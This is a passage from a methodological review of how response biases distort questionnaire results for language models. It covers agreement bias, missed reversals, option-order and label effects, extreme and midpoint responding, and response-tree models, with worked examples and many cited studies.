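The same calculation gives a lean toward "yes" in all five models for Polish, from 3 to 31 points, and mixed results for German.

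A neutral question is a poor reference point if the model's answers to it are also biased, as they seem to have been here. The neutral version always listed the same option first, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "Cap" for 1,241 of 1,246 clauses when asked what they specified about liability, although only 623 contained a cap. When Braun asked whether there was a cap, the model said "yes" for 456 clauses and its accuracy rose from 50% to 80%. Most of the extra "no" answers on this task therefore corrected errors from the neutral version.

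Newer evidence shows that some models do have a preference for "no". In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether it was wise to use a certain tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scored how much each tool would help, from −3 to +3, and they estimated each model's threshold, the score at which it would say "yes" half of the time. A threshold above zero could mean that the model is reluctant to act or that it tends to say "no". To tell these apart, they also asked reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" favors the tool. A preference for "no" raises the threshold in the first wording and lowers it by the same amount in the second, so half the sum of the thresholds measures reluctance and half the difference measures the preference for "no".

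The researchers tested 16 models this way. In four of them (three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B), the preference for "no" accounted for 3 to 4 points of the threshold, and the remainder was within a point of zero, so their apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word "no". The other twelve were still reluctant after the correction. These estimates are rough, because the researchers often had to extrapolate thresholds for models that never said "yes" half of the time. Still, the studies together make it unsafe to assume that language models in general are biased in a particular direction, so researchers have to measure each model's bias in the answer format that the questionnaire uses.

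### When the respondent misses the reversal

Both estimates rely on the respondent understanding that a reverse-keyed item is reversed. Suppose a respondent has no agreement bias but misses the reversal on a share q of the reverse-keyed items, so that it answers "I am not talkative" as if the "not" were absent. On those items it gives θ instead of 2m − θ, and the estimates become

estimated b = q(θ − m)

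estimated θ = m + (1 − q)(θ − m).

In the earlier example, averages of 4.2 and 3.4 gave estimates of 3.4 for the trait and 0.8 for agreement bias. A respondent with a trait of 4.2 and no bias would produce the same averages if it missed the reversal in two thirds of the reverse-keyed items. The averages could therefore come from either a mild extravert that tends to agree or a strong extravert that often misreads reversed items.

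People often make mistakes on reverse-keyed items. *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (2024) reviews studies that flagged between 1% and 36% of respondents for answering items with opposite meanings too similarly. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* cites research in which up to 53% of pupils in grades 3 to 5 misunderstood negatively worded items. In *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items*, Swain, Weathers and Niedrich (2008) varied the wording of items and recorded answers and response times. People made more errors when they needed more mental steps to compare a statement with what they believed. Neither inattention nor acquiescence explained the pattern.

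A language model could miss reversals for a different reason. Two opposite statements about parties share a topic and most of their words. *semanticfa* (2026), which describes software for predicting a questionnaire's structure from its wording, explains that text embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for the meaning of a text) do not represent reverse-keyed items as opposites. Even a model that Hommel and Arslan trained further on correlations between survey items predicted positive correlations for 67% of item pairs, while 59% were positive in people's answers. These findings concern embeddings, not chatbots' answers, but they make it reasonable to suspect that chatbots miss reversals too.

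Comparing b across several traits can help distinguish missed reversals from agreement bias. A habit of agreeing raises b on every trait, whereas missed reversals give b the same sign as θ − m. A respondent that misses two thirds of the reversals has an estimated bias of +0.8 on a trait where its true score is 4.2, and −0.8 on one where its true score is 1.8. If b changes sign between traits where a model is high and traits where it is low, misreading is the better explanation.

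Braun's counts allow a similar check. Llama-3.3-70B said "yes" to "Do you agree?" 38% of the time. If it had no bias toward "yes" or "no", it should say "yes" to "Do you disagree?" between 38% of the time (if it never notices the reversal) and 62% (if it always does). It said "yes" 92% of the time. Mistral-Small-24B also exceeded its range, with 78% against an upper limit of 58%. Missed reversals alone cannot explain these two results, but they could explain those for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, which fall inside their ranges.

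Misreading can also come from more than one feature of an item. In *Misresponse to survey questions*, Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters distinguish three sources of human error: a negation in the item, a main word opposite in meaning to the one in other items, and keying opposite to the rest of the scale. These features do not always occur together. For example, "not quiet" contains a negation and an opposite word, but it is forward-keyed for extraversion.

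In an example from Baumgartner's lecture slides, *Misresponse to Survey Questions*, the strength of the relation between answers and extraversion was 1.17 for "talkative", 0.75 for "not talkative", 0.36 for "quiet" and 0.45 for "not quiet". Using the opposite word produced the clearest loss (−0.55, with an interval from −0.97 to −0.15). The estimated loss from negation was smaller (−0.17), and its interval included zero. Replacing "not talkative" with "quiet" would have removed the negation but left an item less closely related to the trait. When a reverse-keyed item follows the trait more weakly than the forward-keyed items do, part of a high trait level shows up as agreement bias, as it does when some reversals are missed.

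### Opposites that leave room in the middle

Even careful respondents can agree with two opposite statements or disagree with both. *Why Do People Agree With Both Regular and Reversed Items?* argues that this is logical for people near the middle of a trait. For example, people of average height would be expected to disagree with both "I am tall" and "I am short", and to agree with both negations, according to work by Kam and colleagues (2021) described in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (2025).

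Suppose such a person uses 2 for disagreement and 4 for agreement. The estimates then depend on which items the questionnaire includes:

| Items | F | R | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am tall", "I am short" | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| "I am tall", "I am not tall" | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Both of these pairs' statements, plus "I am not short" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the last row, "I am tall" and "I am not short" are the forward-keyed items. Pairing "I am tall" with its opposite, "I am short", gives the right height but a false habit of disagreeing. Pairing it with its negation, "I am not tall", gives no false habit but underestimates the person's height. Using all four statements corrects both errors, at least in this idealized case.

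Disagreement with both opposites is therefore weaker evidence of a response style than agreement with both. Nobody can be both tall and short by the same standard, so a respondent that agrees with both statements has made some kind of error. A negative b on a scale that uses opposite words might reflect a moderate trait or items that do not apply to a machine. A chatbot that disagrees with both "I like to go to parties" and "I avoid parties" may be answering as accurately as it can. Disagreement with both is as contradictory as agreement with both when a pair leaves no middle, such as "alive" and "dead", but personality questionnaires contain few such pairs.

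A related problem arises when the two sets of items differ in strength. "I am the life of the party" is a strong claim that many sociable people would reject, whereas almost anyone could agree with "I sometimes enjoy a quiet evening". If wording alone shifts the answers to forward-keyed items by e_F points and the raw answers to reverse-keyed items by e_R, the estimated bias is off by (e_F + e_R)/2 and the estimated trait by (e_F − e_R)/2. Strong wording in both sets therefore produces answers that look like a habit of disagreeing, and mild wording has the opposite effect. When one set is strong and the other mild, the wording mainly distorts the trait estimate.

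### The ends of the scale

The additive equation allows any value of x, but a respondent on a five-point scale cannot answer 5.5. If a respondent has a trait of 4.5 and an agreement bias of 1, the equation predicts averages of 5.5 on forward-keyed items and 2.5 on reverse-keyed items. The scale caps the first average at 5, so the estimates are a trait of 4.25 and a bias of 0.75.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the distance of the estimated trait from 3 and the size of the estimated bias b add up to at most 2. A model with an estimated trait of 5 must therefore have an estimated bias of zero, however strongly it tends to agree. This makes ranking models by b risky if some have much more extreme traits than others. A model that scores near the end of every scale may seem to have little agreement bias only because the scale leaves no room for more.

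A habit of choosing end points can exaggerate b instead. If the respondent with averages of 4.2 and 3.4 gave only answers above the midpoint and moved them all to 5, both averages would be 5. The estimated bias would rise from 0.8 to 2, and the trait estimate would move to the midpoint. Researchers with access to a model's answer probabilities can reduce rounding errors by using the average those probabilities imply, but the limits of the scale remain.

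### Whether reversed items do more harm than good

Survey researchers disagree about whether to use reverse-keyed items. Weijters and Baumgartner (2012), in *Misresponse to Reversed and Negated Items in Surveys*, reviewed the literature and data on 1,330 marketing-research items. They favor keeping reversed items because these control for acquiescence, interrupt careless answering and cover more of what a scale is supposed to measure. But they warn that reversed items can lower reliability and make one trait look like two, with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items forming separate groups.

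van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, went further and recommended against them. They analysed the answers of 700 patients with inflammatory bowel disease to a fatigue questionnaire with ten items about fatigue, such as "I feel tired", and ten about fitness, such as "I feel fit". If reversal prevented bias, they reasoned, two items with the same content and opposite directions should agree better than two items with slightly different content and the same direction. They did not. After recoding, the answers differed by at least three points in an average of 5.4% of cases for the first kind of pair and 5.0% for the second. The average correlations were 0.63 and 0.65.

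These differences are small, so the study is stronger evidence that reversal did not help than that it did much harm. Van Sonderen and colleagues nevertheless preferred a ten-item version with all items in one direction. They argued that people who agree with everything will also agree with reversed items, and that reversal adds mistakes by inattentive or confused people.

That argument misses the main benefit of reversed items in a study of language models, which is that they reveal the habit even if they don't cure it. Van Sonderen and colleagues accept that without reversed items, an acquiescent respondent looks the same as one who means to agree with every item. Their objection that agreement with both directions can also come from inattention or confusion is more serious, because it applies directly to b. It justifies writing better reversed items and being careful about what to call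 the habit, but it doesn't justify giving up the measurement.

*Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire* recommends removing "My life has no clear purpose" from a five-item scale, because people answered it poorly and it merely negates another item. Removing it may well improve the scale for people, but it was the only reverse-keyed item, so b can't be estimated from the remaining four.

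### Checking the estimate

One useful check is to replace negated items with negation-free reversals, such as "I keep quiet around strangers" for "I do not talk to strangers", and recalculate b. If b falls sharply, the model was probably misreading "not". *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) used both types of reversal with language models, reversing each question once by inserting a negation and once by paraphrasing without one. Negation does not seem to be the main problem in the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested, since restricting the analysis to negation-free reversals barely changed their results.

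Matched opposite pairs provide more information. The researcher pairs each forward-keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one of similar strength on the same subject, and has several people confirm that the two are opposites. Where possible, the researcher also includes the negation of each statement, as in the example about height. Each statement should go in a separate conversation, so that the model's answer to "I am tall" cannot influence its answer to "I am short".

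Each pair then gives its own estimate of b, the mean of the two raw answers minus the midpoint. Five pairs with values of 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5 and 1 average 0.8, and so do five pairs with values of 0, 0, 2, 0 and 2, so readers can't tell the two patterns apart if researchers report only the average. A general habit of agreeing would produce the first pattern. In the second, the model answered three pairs consistently and strongly agreed with both sides of the other two, which suggests a problem with those statements.

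Human answers to the same items can show whether the two sets differ in strength. If people average 3.5 on the forward-keyed items and 3.1 on the reverse-keyed ones, their estimated b is 0.3. A language model with averages of 4.2 and 3.4 has a b of 0.8, of which 0.3 may be due to mild wording, so its bias relative to people is 0.5. This comparison also subtracts people's own agreement bias, but that was small on average in the large sample that Sühr and colleagues used. Averages for individual items work best because they also identify statements that nearly everyone accepts. The comparison cannot correct for statements that are mild for a person but meaningless for a machine, so the researcher should also calculate b without the items that presuppose a body or a private life.

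## Separating position and label bias from agreement

Reverse-keyed items separate a trait from a habit of agreeing, but they cannot separate that habit from a preference for the last option or the number 5. Rewording a statement changes its meaning but leaves the answer scale unchanged, usually with "strongly agree" last and numbered 5. An estimate of agreement bias from regular and reverse-keyed items therefore includes all three habits. Meyer and colleagues define response bias this broadly, as a pull toward one end of the scale or toward one labeled option. To find out which habit a model has, researchers must change the scale as well as the statements.

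### Crossing keying with order

The basic design presents each item in four ways. The researcher writes a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed version and gives each one twice, once with "strongly agree" at the end of the list and once with it at the start, in separate conversations. "Strongly agree" counts as 5 wherever it stands, so x still measures agreement. The additive model gains one term:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + o·c + noise

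Here o is +1 when "agree" comes last and −1 when it comes first, and c is the position bias in points. A positive c means a preference for later options.

Suppose a model gives these average answers, before recoding, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | "Agree" last (o = +1) | "Agree" first (o = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed items | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Reverse-keyed items | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Adding and subtracting the four averages isolates each quantity:

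θ = 3 + (4.1 + 3.5 − 3.3 − 2.7)/4 = 3.4

b = (4.1 + 3.5 + 3.3 + 2.7)/4 − 3 = 0.4

c = (4.1 − 3.5 + 3.3 − 2.7)/4 = 0.3

A researcher who used only the first order would get averages of 4.1 and 3.3, with a mean of 3.7, and report an agreement bias of 0.7. With only the second order, the same model would appear to have a bias of 0.1. The trait estimate is 3.4 in both cases, because a preference for the last option raises or lowers both averages equally. On a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, this effect would not cancel out, and the same model would score 4.1 in the first order and 3.5 in the second.

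The four averages also check the additive model. The remaining contrast, (4.1 − 3.5 − 3.3 + 2.7)/4, is zero here, so the trait affects answers equally in both orders. If a model with no response style answers a share q of the reversed-scale items as if "strongly agree" were still last, the contrast becomes q(θ − m). The trait estimate moves toward the midpoint by the same amount, as it does when a model misses reversed wording. A contrast far from zero suggests that the model misread the reversed scale, and the researcher should not interpret the other estimates until this is resolved.

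Position bias is easier to measure than agreement bias because each item serves as its own comparison. It doesn't matter if some statements are stronger than others, and the researcher can estimate c without reverse-keyed items. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes such a check on survey answers from Phi-3-mini, a small model imitating members of different demographic groups. Reversing the scale in half of the samples changed the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in every group the change was consistent with a preference for later options. On a scale from 1 to 5, this would be a difference of 0.8 points between the orders, or a c of 0.4.

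### Place or number

Researchers can reverse a scale by moving only the wording or by moving each number along with its wording. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, asked models to rate hypothetical people and situations, and moved only the wording. If "strongly agree" moves from last to first this way, its number also changes from 5 to 1, so a model that favors the number 5 will appear to have a position bias. Moving the number too changes only the option's position.

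To separate the two habits, the researcher adds relabeling as a third factor. This gives four formats, in which three control respondents obtain the following agreement scores:

| Format, from first option to last | Always strongly agrees | Always picks the last option | Always picks "5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 = strongly disagree … 5 = strongly agree | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 = strongly disagree … 1 = strongly agree | 5 | 5 | 1 |
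| 1 = strongly agree … 5 = strongly disagree | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 = strongly agree … 1 = strongly disagree | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The three respondents give identical answers in the usual format, and the last two still do if the researcher adds only the third format. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), which measures agreement with utilitarian moral statements, includes all four formats on a seven-point scale. Their stated purpose was to reduce bias, but the same prompts could also be used to measure it.

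The additive model then needs a term n·l, where n is +1 when the agreeing answers have the high numbers and −1 when they have the low ones. The label bias l is positive if the model prefers high numbers. Suppose the model in the worked example averages 3.7, 3.3, 3.1 and 3.5 in the four formats, in the order of the table, with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Then

c = (3.7 + 3.3 − 3.1 − 3.5)/4 = 0.1

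l = (3.7 − 3.3 − 3.1 + 3.5)/4 = 0.2

The first and third formats alone would have given a position bias estimate of 0.3, but two thirds of that came from a preference for high numbers. With both keyings, this design requires presenting each item eight times.

*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) randomly assigns six labels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to the numbers 1 to 6 on each run of a 100-item personality questionnaire. Over many runs, each number therefore stands for each label about equally often. But a scale on which 2 means "strongly agree" and 3 means "disagree" is harder to follow, and misreadings would pull the scores toward the middle. If the numbers always appear in ascending order, this method also can't distinguish a preference for a number from a preference for its position.

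The middle option is third and numbered 3 in all four regular formats, so they cannot detect a preference for the middle.

### Options without a natural order

An agreement scale has only two sensible orders, but a list of political parties or personal values can appear in any order. With k options there are k! orders, which is 24 for four options and 120 for five. In rotation, the researcher moves the first option to the end, asks again, and repeats until every option has been in every place once. This takes only k runs, so Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, describe it as the main established remedy.

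Rotation balances the position of each option but not the order of neighbouring options. In the rotations of A, B, C and D, B directly follows A three times out of four and never directly precedes it. Also running each rotation in reverse corrects this but requires 2k runs in total. Every option then appears twice in each position. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) uses the same balance for models that grade answers by choosing from a list of scores.

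A rotation must be complete to work. If a model refuses to answer when a certain option comes first, the remaining runs no longer put every option in each position equally often, and the average acquires a false position effect. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) handles this by dropping any item with an incomplete cycle, a rule fixed in the scoring software before any model ran. If models refuse sensitive items most often, this rule will disproportionately remove those items, so researchers should report how many they dropped.

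With a fixed number of runs, varying the order of the options is usually more useful than repeating one order. Didenko and colleagues cite evidence for this, but their own study of cultural values ran each item 30 or 50 times in one fixed order. They relied on a pilot that found no substantial order effects, although their records lack its sample size and effect sizes. Each item offers two defensible courses of action, one of which counts toward the score. The team later found that the counted option came second in 129 of the 141 items where a keyword rule could identify it. A control respondent that always picks the second option would therefore score 0.91 out of 1 on those items without holding any cultural values. The team acknowledges that a preference for one position would shift a model's score, and plans to rerun some models in both orders.

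### What averaging removes and hides

Averaging over balanced orders removes both c and the evidence of position bias from the score. On a five-point scale, a respondent that always picks the last option has the same average as one that always picks "neither agree nor disagree". With two options, the average is 50–50 for a model that always answers "A", one that answers at random, and one that prefers each option half the time.

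Option order can change a model's answers to individual items with little effect on the average. The conflict rate, which is the share of items on which the choice changes when the options are reordered, can detect this. The Korean study used questions in which one of three options was "unknown". A single fixed order would have misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but order alone made the model switch between "unknown" and a substantive answer on 7.8% of the items.

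Some changes would occur even if the order stayed the same, so the conflict rate needs a baseline too. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) provides one for JEV, a model that chooses between pairs of statements. When the researchers repeated 493 identical requests, the winner changed in 1.4% of cases. When they swapped the options, it changed in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. On a probability scale from 0 to 1, the average position bias was 0.036 toward the second option in the first study and almost zero in the second. c can therefore be near zero even when order affects individual items, because the effects can cancel out.

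*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that when a model's choice changes with the order of the options, the model is indifferent between them and, forced to choose, settles on a placeholder such as "A". In support, it reports that choices fit a stable ranking of options much better after averaging over both orders. But averaging removes position bias in either case, so the fit would also improve if the model had real preferences that the bias sometimes overrode.

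*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested more directly where order matters, by first measuring a model's belief in each option on its own. When shuffling changed the answer, both answers were mostly among the few options the model already ranked highest. This fits the idea that order acts as a tie-breaker, although the top options need not be exactly tied. But Tjuatja and colleagues, who tested older models with reversed options and four other changes to survey questions, found that these models, unlike people, were no more likely to change their answers when they had been uncertain at first. To call a model moderate, a researcher has to show that it gave moderate answers in each order, not only that its average was near the midpoint.

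### Census questions and the letter A

The best-known demonstration of these problems used questions about facts rather than opinions. In 2023 Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey. The questions covered subjects such as sex, income and health insurance. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer letter and compared the results with survey answers from about 3.2 million people.

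They measured the spread of the answers with normalized entropy, which is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when one option is certain. A 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97, and a 90–10 split has 0.47. In the census, entropy varies greatly between questions. People split almost evenly on sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Among base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, entropy depended mostly on model size and hardly on the question. Larger models gave more evenly spread answers.

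To find out why, the researchers shuffled the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They used every possible order for questions with up to six answers and at most 5,000 orders for longer ones, or at most 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. A respondent that ignores order would choose each letter equally often across the shuffles, so they defined A-bias as the average probability of "A" minus 1/k, where k is the number of answers. Every model had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which chose "A" almost regardless of the question. The low entropy of these models came mostly from a preference for a letter rather than a firm answer.

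Averaged over the orders, the base models' answers had an entropy of about 1 on every question, whatever the model's size. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but their answers were still closer to uniform than to the census. Even for GPT-4, the model most similar to people, answers were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This finding offers a simple explanation for earlier claims about whose opinions models represent. Suppose a model answers every yes/no question 50–50. It is 10 percentage points away from a group that splits 60–40 and 40 points away from a group that splits 90–10, so it seems to represent the first group better, even if its training data came from the second. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern throughout the census data: the more evenly a group's answers were spread across the options, the more similar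 every model seemed to that group.

They then repeated the analysis with opinion polls. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier found that base models were most aligned with lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans, and that models reflected people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Within their demographic categories, the well-matched groups had responses spread most evenly across the answer options, and the poorly matched groups had the least even spread. Three large instruction-trained models did not follow this pattern before the adjustment, so evenness does not explain every such result. But a claim that a model represents a certain group should include the ranking of groups that a uniformly random respondent would produce. If the model's ranking is the same, it probably reflects how evenly each group's answers are spread rather than what the model has learned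 about the groups.

Shuffling answers under fixed letters cannot show whether a model picks an answer because it is labeled "A" or because it comes first. In a further experiment with five families of base models, the researchers randomized the letters and positions separately, with 3,000 combinations per question. Both biases were common, but label bias was more common, and position bias declined more as models grew. The researchers suspected that models favored "A" because it often begins English sentences. When they replaced "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, small models favored "I" instead. When they used letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, label bias became somewhat less common but position bias grew, so the answer order still needs to be varied with such labels.

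### Newer models and models that reason

Later studies found preferences for other positions. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an experiment in which all nine models were more likely to choose an answer when it was last than when it was first. Llama-3.1-8B chose an answer more than 20 times as often when it was moved to the end. Reversing the options left the answer unchanged on 69% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama-3.3-70B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, but 68% for the small Mistral-7B. Model size therefore does not reliably predict how much order affects the answers.

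Order still affects some leading 2026 models. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026) had four models choose which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. Each pair appeared in both orders, with the models' reasoning turned off. The winner changed with the order in 46% of decisive pairs for Claude Sonnet 5, 44% for Qwen3.8-27B, 20% for Gemma4-31B and 19% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Yazan counted conflicting answers as ties, which prevents position bias from creating a false winner but pulls every quality's score toward 50%. The rankings for Claude and Qwen are therefore less precise than those for the other two. The first option was always labeled A and the second B, so the bias could be toward either the label or the position.

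The direction and size of the bias also depend on the questions and the answer format. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) counted how often three models chose each answer position in scenarios about nuclear policy. On one set of two-option questions, GPT chose the second option 62% of the time, Claude 55% and Gemini 50%. On another set, all three were within a quarter of a percentage point of an even split. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) varied the order of the options and their letters separately. Changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect. Most order effects were small, but GPT-5 mini leaned toward the first option by 16 percentage points when it restated its verdict openly, and toward the last by 23 points when it answered yes or no. A researcher cannot correct for a bias like this with an estimate from another questionnaire or answer format.

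Reasoning before answering might remove position bias, and on exam questions it largely does. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to each position from A to D on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When models answered directly, without examples, accuracy varied across the four positions by 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Telling the models to think step by step reduced the variation to 5.1 points for Qwen and 1.5 for DeepSeek, but did not change it for GPT-5.2. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy still varied by 20.8 points with that instruction. Order had almost no effect on DeepSeek models in thinking mode, in which they write long chains of reasoning before answering.

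Unlike an exam question, a questionnaire item usually has no correct answer that reasoning can find. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on economic choices, which depend on preference. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first increased the estimated position bias in all four (from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1, for example) and reversed its direction in Qwen 3. Reasoning also generally made the choices more deterministic, which may explain part of the increase. These were small models prompted to reason, so the result may not apply to large models trained to reason. But it means that robustness on exams is not enough to justify giving a reasoning model a questionnaire in only one order.

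## Measuring extreme and midpoint responding

Neither reversing the answer scale nor using reverse-keyed items can reveal a habit of choosing the end points or the middle. Suppose two respondents are equally and only slightly extraverted. One tends to choose end points and answers 5 to "I am the life of the party" and 1 to "I keep quiet around strangers". The other answers 4 and 2. After recoding, the first respondent scores 5 and the second scores 4. Agreement bias, b = (F + R)/2 − 3, is zero for both, because each pair of answers averages 3.

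Agreement bias pushes every raw answer in the same direction, whereas extreme responding pushes answers away from the midpoint on both sides. Leaving out noise and agreement bias, this can be written as

x = m + g·k(θ − m),

where g is a stretch factor. It is large for a respondent that likes end points and close to zero for one that likes the middle. With a trait θ of 3.5, a g of 2 gives answers of 4 and 2, and a g of 4 gives 5 and 1. The questionnaire reveals only the product g(θ − m), so a slight lean with a large stretch looks the same as a strong lean with none. Extreme responding cannot turn an introvert into an extravert, but it can make a mild extravert look like an extreme one, even on a perfectly balanced scale.

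### Three indices

Researchers usually measure the two habits with the share of answers at either end point, the share at the midpoint, and the spread within a respondent, which is the standard deviation of its raw answers. On a balanced scale from 1 to 5, some simple respondents get these values:

| Respondent | End-point share | Midpoint share | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
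| Always 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to forward-keyed items, 2 to reverse-keyed ones | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 to forward-keyed items, 1 to reverse-keyed ones | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Uniformly random, on average | 0.4 | 0.2 | about 1.4 |

The spread alone cannot distinguish "always 3" from "always 5", so it should accompany the other two indices. It also has to be calculated from the raw answers, because after recoding the respondent in the fourth row has a 5 on every item and a spread of zero. A respondent who answers at random picks an end point 40% of the time on a five-point scale but only 18% of the time on an eleven-point one, so the shares cannot be compared across scales with different numbers of options.

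On a questionnaire about a single trait, none of the indices separates habit from content, because a very sociable person has good reason to answer 5 to every forward-keyed item about parties. Kieruj and Moors describe Greenleaf's 1992 solution of counting extreme answers across many items on unrelated subjects. Someone may feel strongly about religion or noise, but few people feel strongly about everything. Kieruj and Moors chose 18 weakly correlated attitude items from earlier rounds of their Dutch panel.

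In *Probable but Not Valid*, people gave end-point answers 27% of the time, compared with 2.4% for gpt-5.4-mini. Such compressed scale use is common when models simulate survey respondents. Eighteen items give a rough estimate of a respondent's share of end-point answers. If the true share is 27%, the observed share has a standard error of √(0.27 × 0.73/n), which is 10 percentage points with 18 independent items and 4 points with 100. Correlated items carry less information, so the standard error is larger.

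Using items on unrelated subjects may not be enough to separate a language model's response style from its views. Training could teach a model to strongly endorse honesty, fairness and kindness, which a survey researcher might treat as unrelated subjects. Reporting the share of people who choose an end point on each item helps, because it shows which statements nearly everyone answers that way.

The researcher should also compute the indices within each run, before averaging any answers. Otherwise, a model that switches between 1 and 5 from run to run will seem to give midpoint answers.

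### Splitting an answer into steps

Response-tree models try to estimate the trait and the habits together. They treat an answer as the result of what *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) calls "a series of mental questions". On a five-point agreement scale, the usual questions are whether to choose the midpoint, whether to agree or disagree, and whether to do so strongly. Let M be the probability of choosing the midpoint, A the probability of agreeing for a respondent that has not chosen it, and E the probability of then choosing the end point. Multiplying along the branches gives the probability of each answer:

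P(3) = M

P(5) = (1 − M)·A·E

P(4) = (1 − M)·A·(1 − E)

P(2) = (1 − M)·(1 − A)·(1 − E)

P(1) = (1 − M)·(1 − A)·E

Suppose two respondents both agree with a forward-keyed item 75% of the time when they take a side. The first often chooses the midpoint and seldom an endpoint (M = 0.4, E = 0.1), which gives an expected answer of 3.33. The second does the opposite (M = 0.1, E = 0.6), which gives 3.72. Ordinary scoring would rank the second higher on the trait, whereas the tree attributes the whole difference to M and E.

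To fit such a model, the researcher splits each answer into yes/no variables. An answer of 4 becomes "not midpoint, agrees, not extreme". An answer of 3 becomes "midpoint", and the other two variables are missing. Each variable then gets its own equation, typically

P(yes) = exp(η − β)/(1 + exp(η − β)),

where η describes the respondent and β the item. In the simplest version, the trait alone determines agreement, and two separate habits determine the other steps. Other trees ask different questions. The one in *fIRTree* (2021) begins with whether the person responds at all, which could be useful for models that refuse.

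The order of the steps need not match any order in time. Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger (2026), in *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models*, point out that a tree may equally well begin with agreement and deal with the midpoint afterwards. Their own tree does this for a six-point scale, where the two central options together serve as the midpoint.

The simple version's assumption that the trait does not influence intensity is more doubtful. People with a strong trait have more reason to choose "strongly agree", and Meiser and colleagues found evidence of this in the answers of 477 people to eight items about how well they monitor their own thinking. For one of the two traits, the average influence weakened along the tree, from 2.96 on agreement to 2.02 on the choice between central and outer options and 1.32 on the choice of an end point.

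Ignoring the trait's influence on extreme answers can make a response style appear where none exists. Merhof, Böhm and Meiser (2023), in *Separation of Traits and Extreme Response Style in IRTree Models*, simulated people whose answers on a four-point scale depended only on a trait, then fitted a tree with a separate factor for extreme responding. When the trait levels matched the items, so that agreement and disagreement were about equally common, the factor did not correlate with the trait. When they raised the average trait level by half a standard deviation, the correlation rose to 0.44, and at a full standard deviation it was 0.74. A researcher would have concluded that people high in the trait prefer end points, although nobody in the simulation had that preference. The estimated ranking of people on the trait remained almost as accurate.

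Letting the trait also influence the extreme step almost removed the false habit. This version is safer for language models, whose answers are often lopsided because they agree with most statements that sound good.

Tree models also usually assume that a response style affects every item and every respondent equally. Meiser and colleagues cite an application in which response styles influenced answers more as a long test went on, which suggests that people were making less effort. They recommend using items that range from easy to hard to agree with and measuring more than one trait, since a response style should appear on all of them.

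Sample size is a practical obstacle. The smallest samples that Merhof and colleagues simulated had 100 respondents, more than the 56 models in the panel that Meyer and colleagues tested, and models from one family are hardly independent respondents. For a single model, a researcher with access to its answer probabilities can calculate the steps directly for each item:

M = P(3), A = (P(4) + P(5))/(1 − M), E = (P(1) + P(5))/(1 − M).

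These probabilities can also be used to check the simple tree. If intensity reflects only response style, the share of 5s among agreeing answers should equal the share of 1s among disagreeing ones. A large difference on most items would mean that content affects intensity too, or that the model is biased toward one end of the scale.

### What a middle answer can mean

A high midpoint share may come from a habit of choosing the middle, but people also choose it for other reasons, which Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) review in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*. People may choose the same middle option because neither the statement nor its opposite fits them, because they lack information or do not understand the item, because their behavior varies too much between situations, or because they would rather keep their opinion private.

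A neutral answer can express a genuine position. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 language models two ways to avoid taking a side, "equal preference" and "depends". When stating their preferences, the models chose one of these options between 48.2% and 100% of the time, and some, such as Qwen-3-8B, mostly chose "depends". Equal preference is a position, whereas "depends" means that the question omits information needed to answer it. A questionnaire with a single middle option can't distinguish between these answers, and a forced-choice format doesn't allow either of them.

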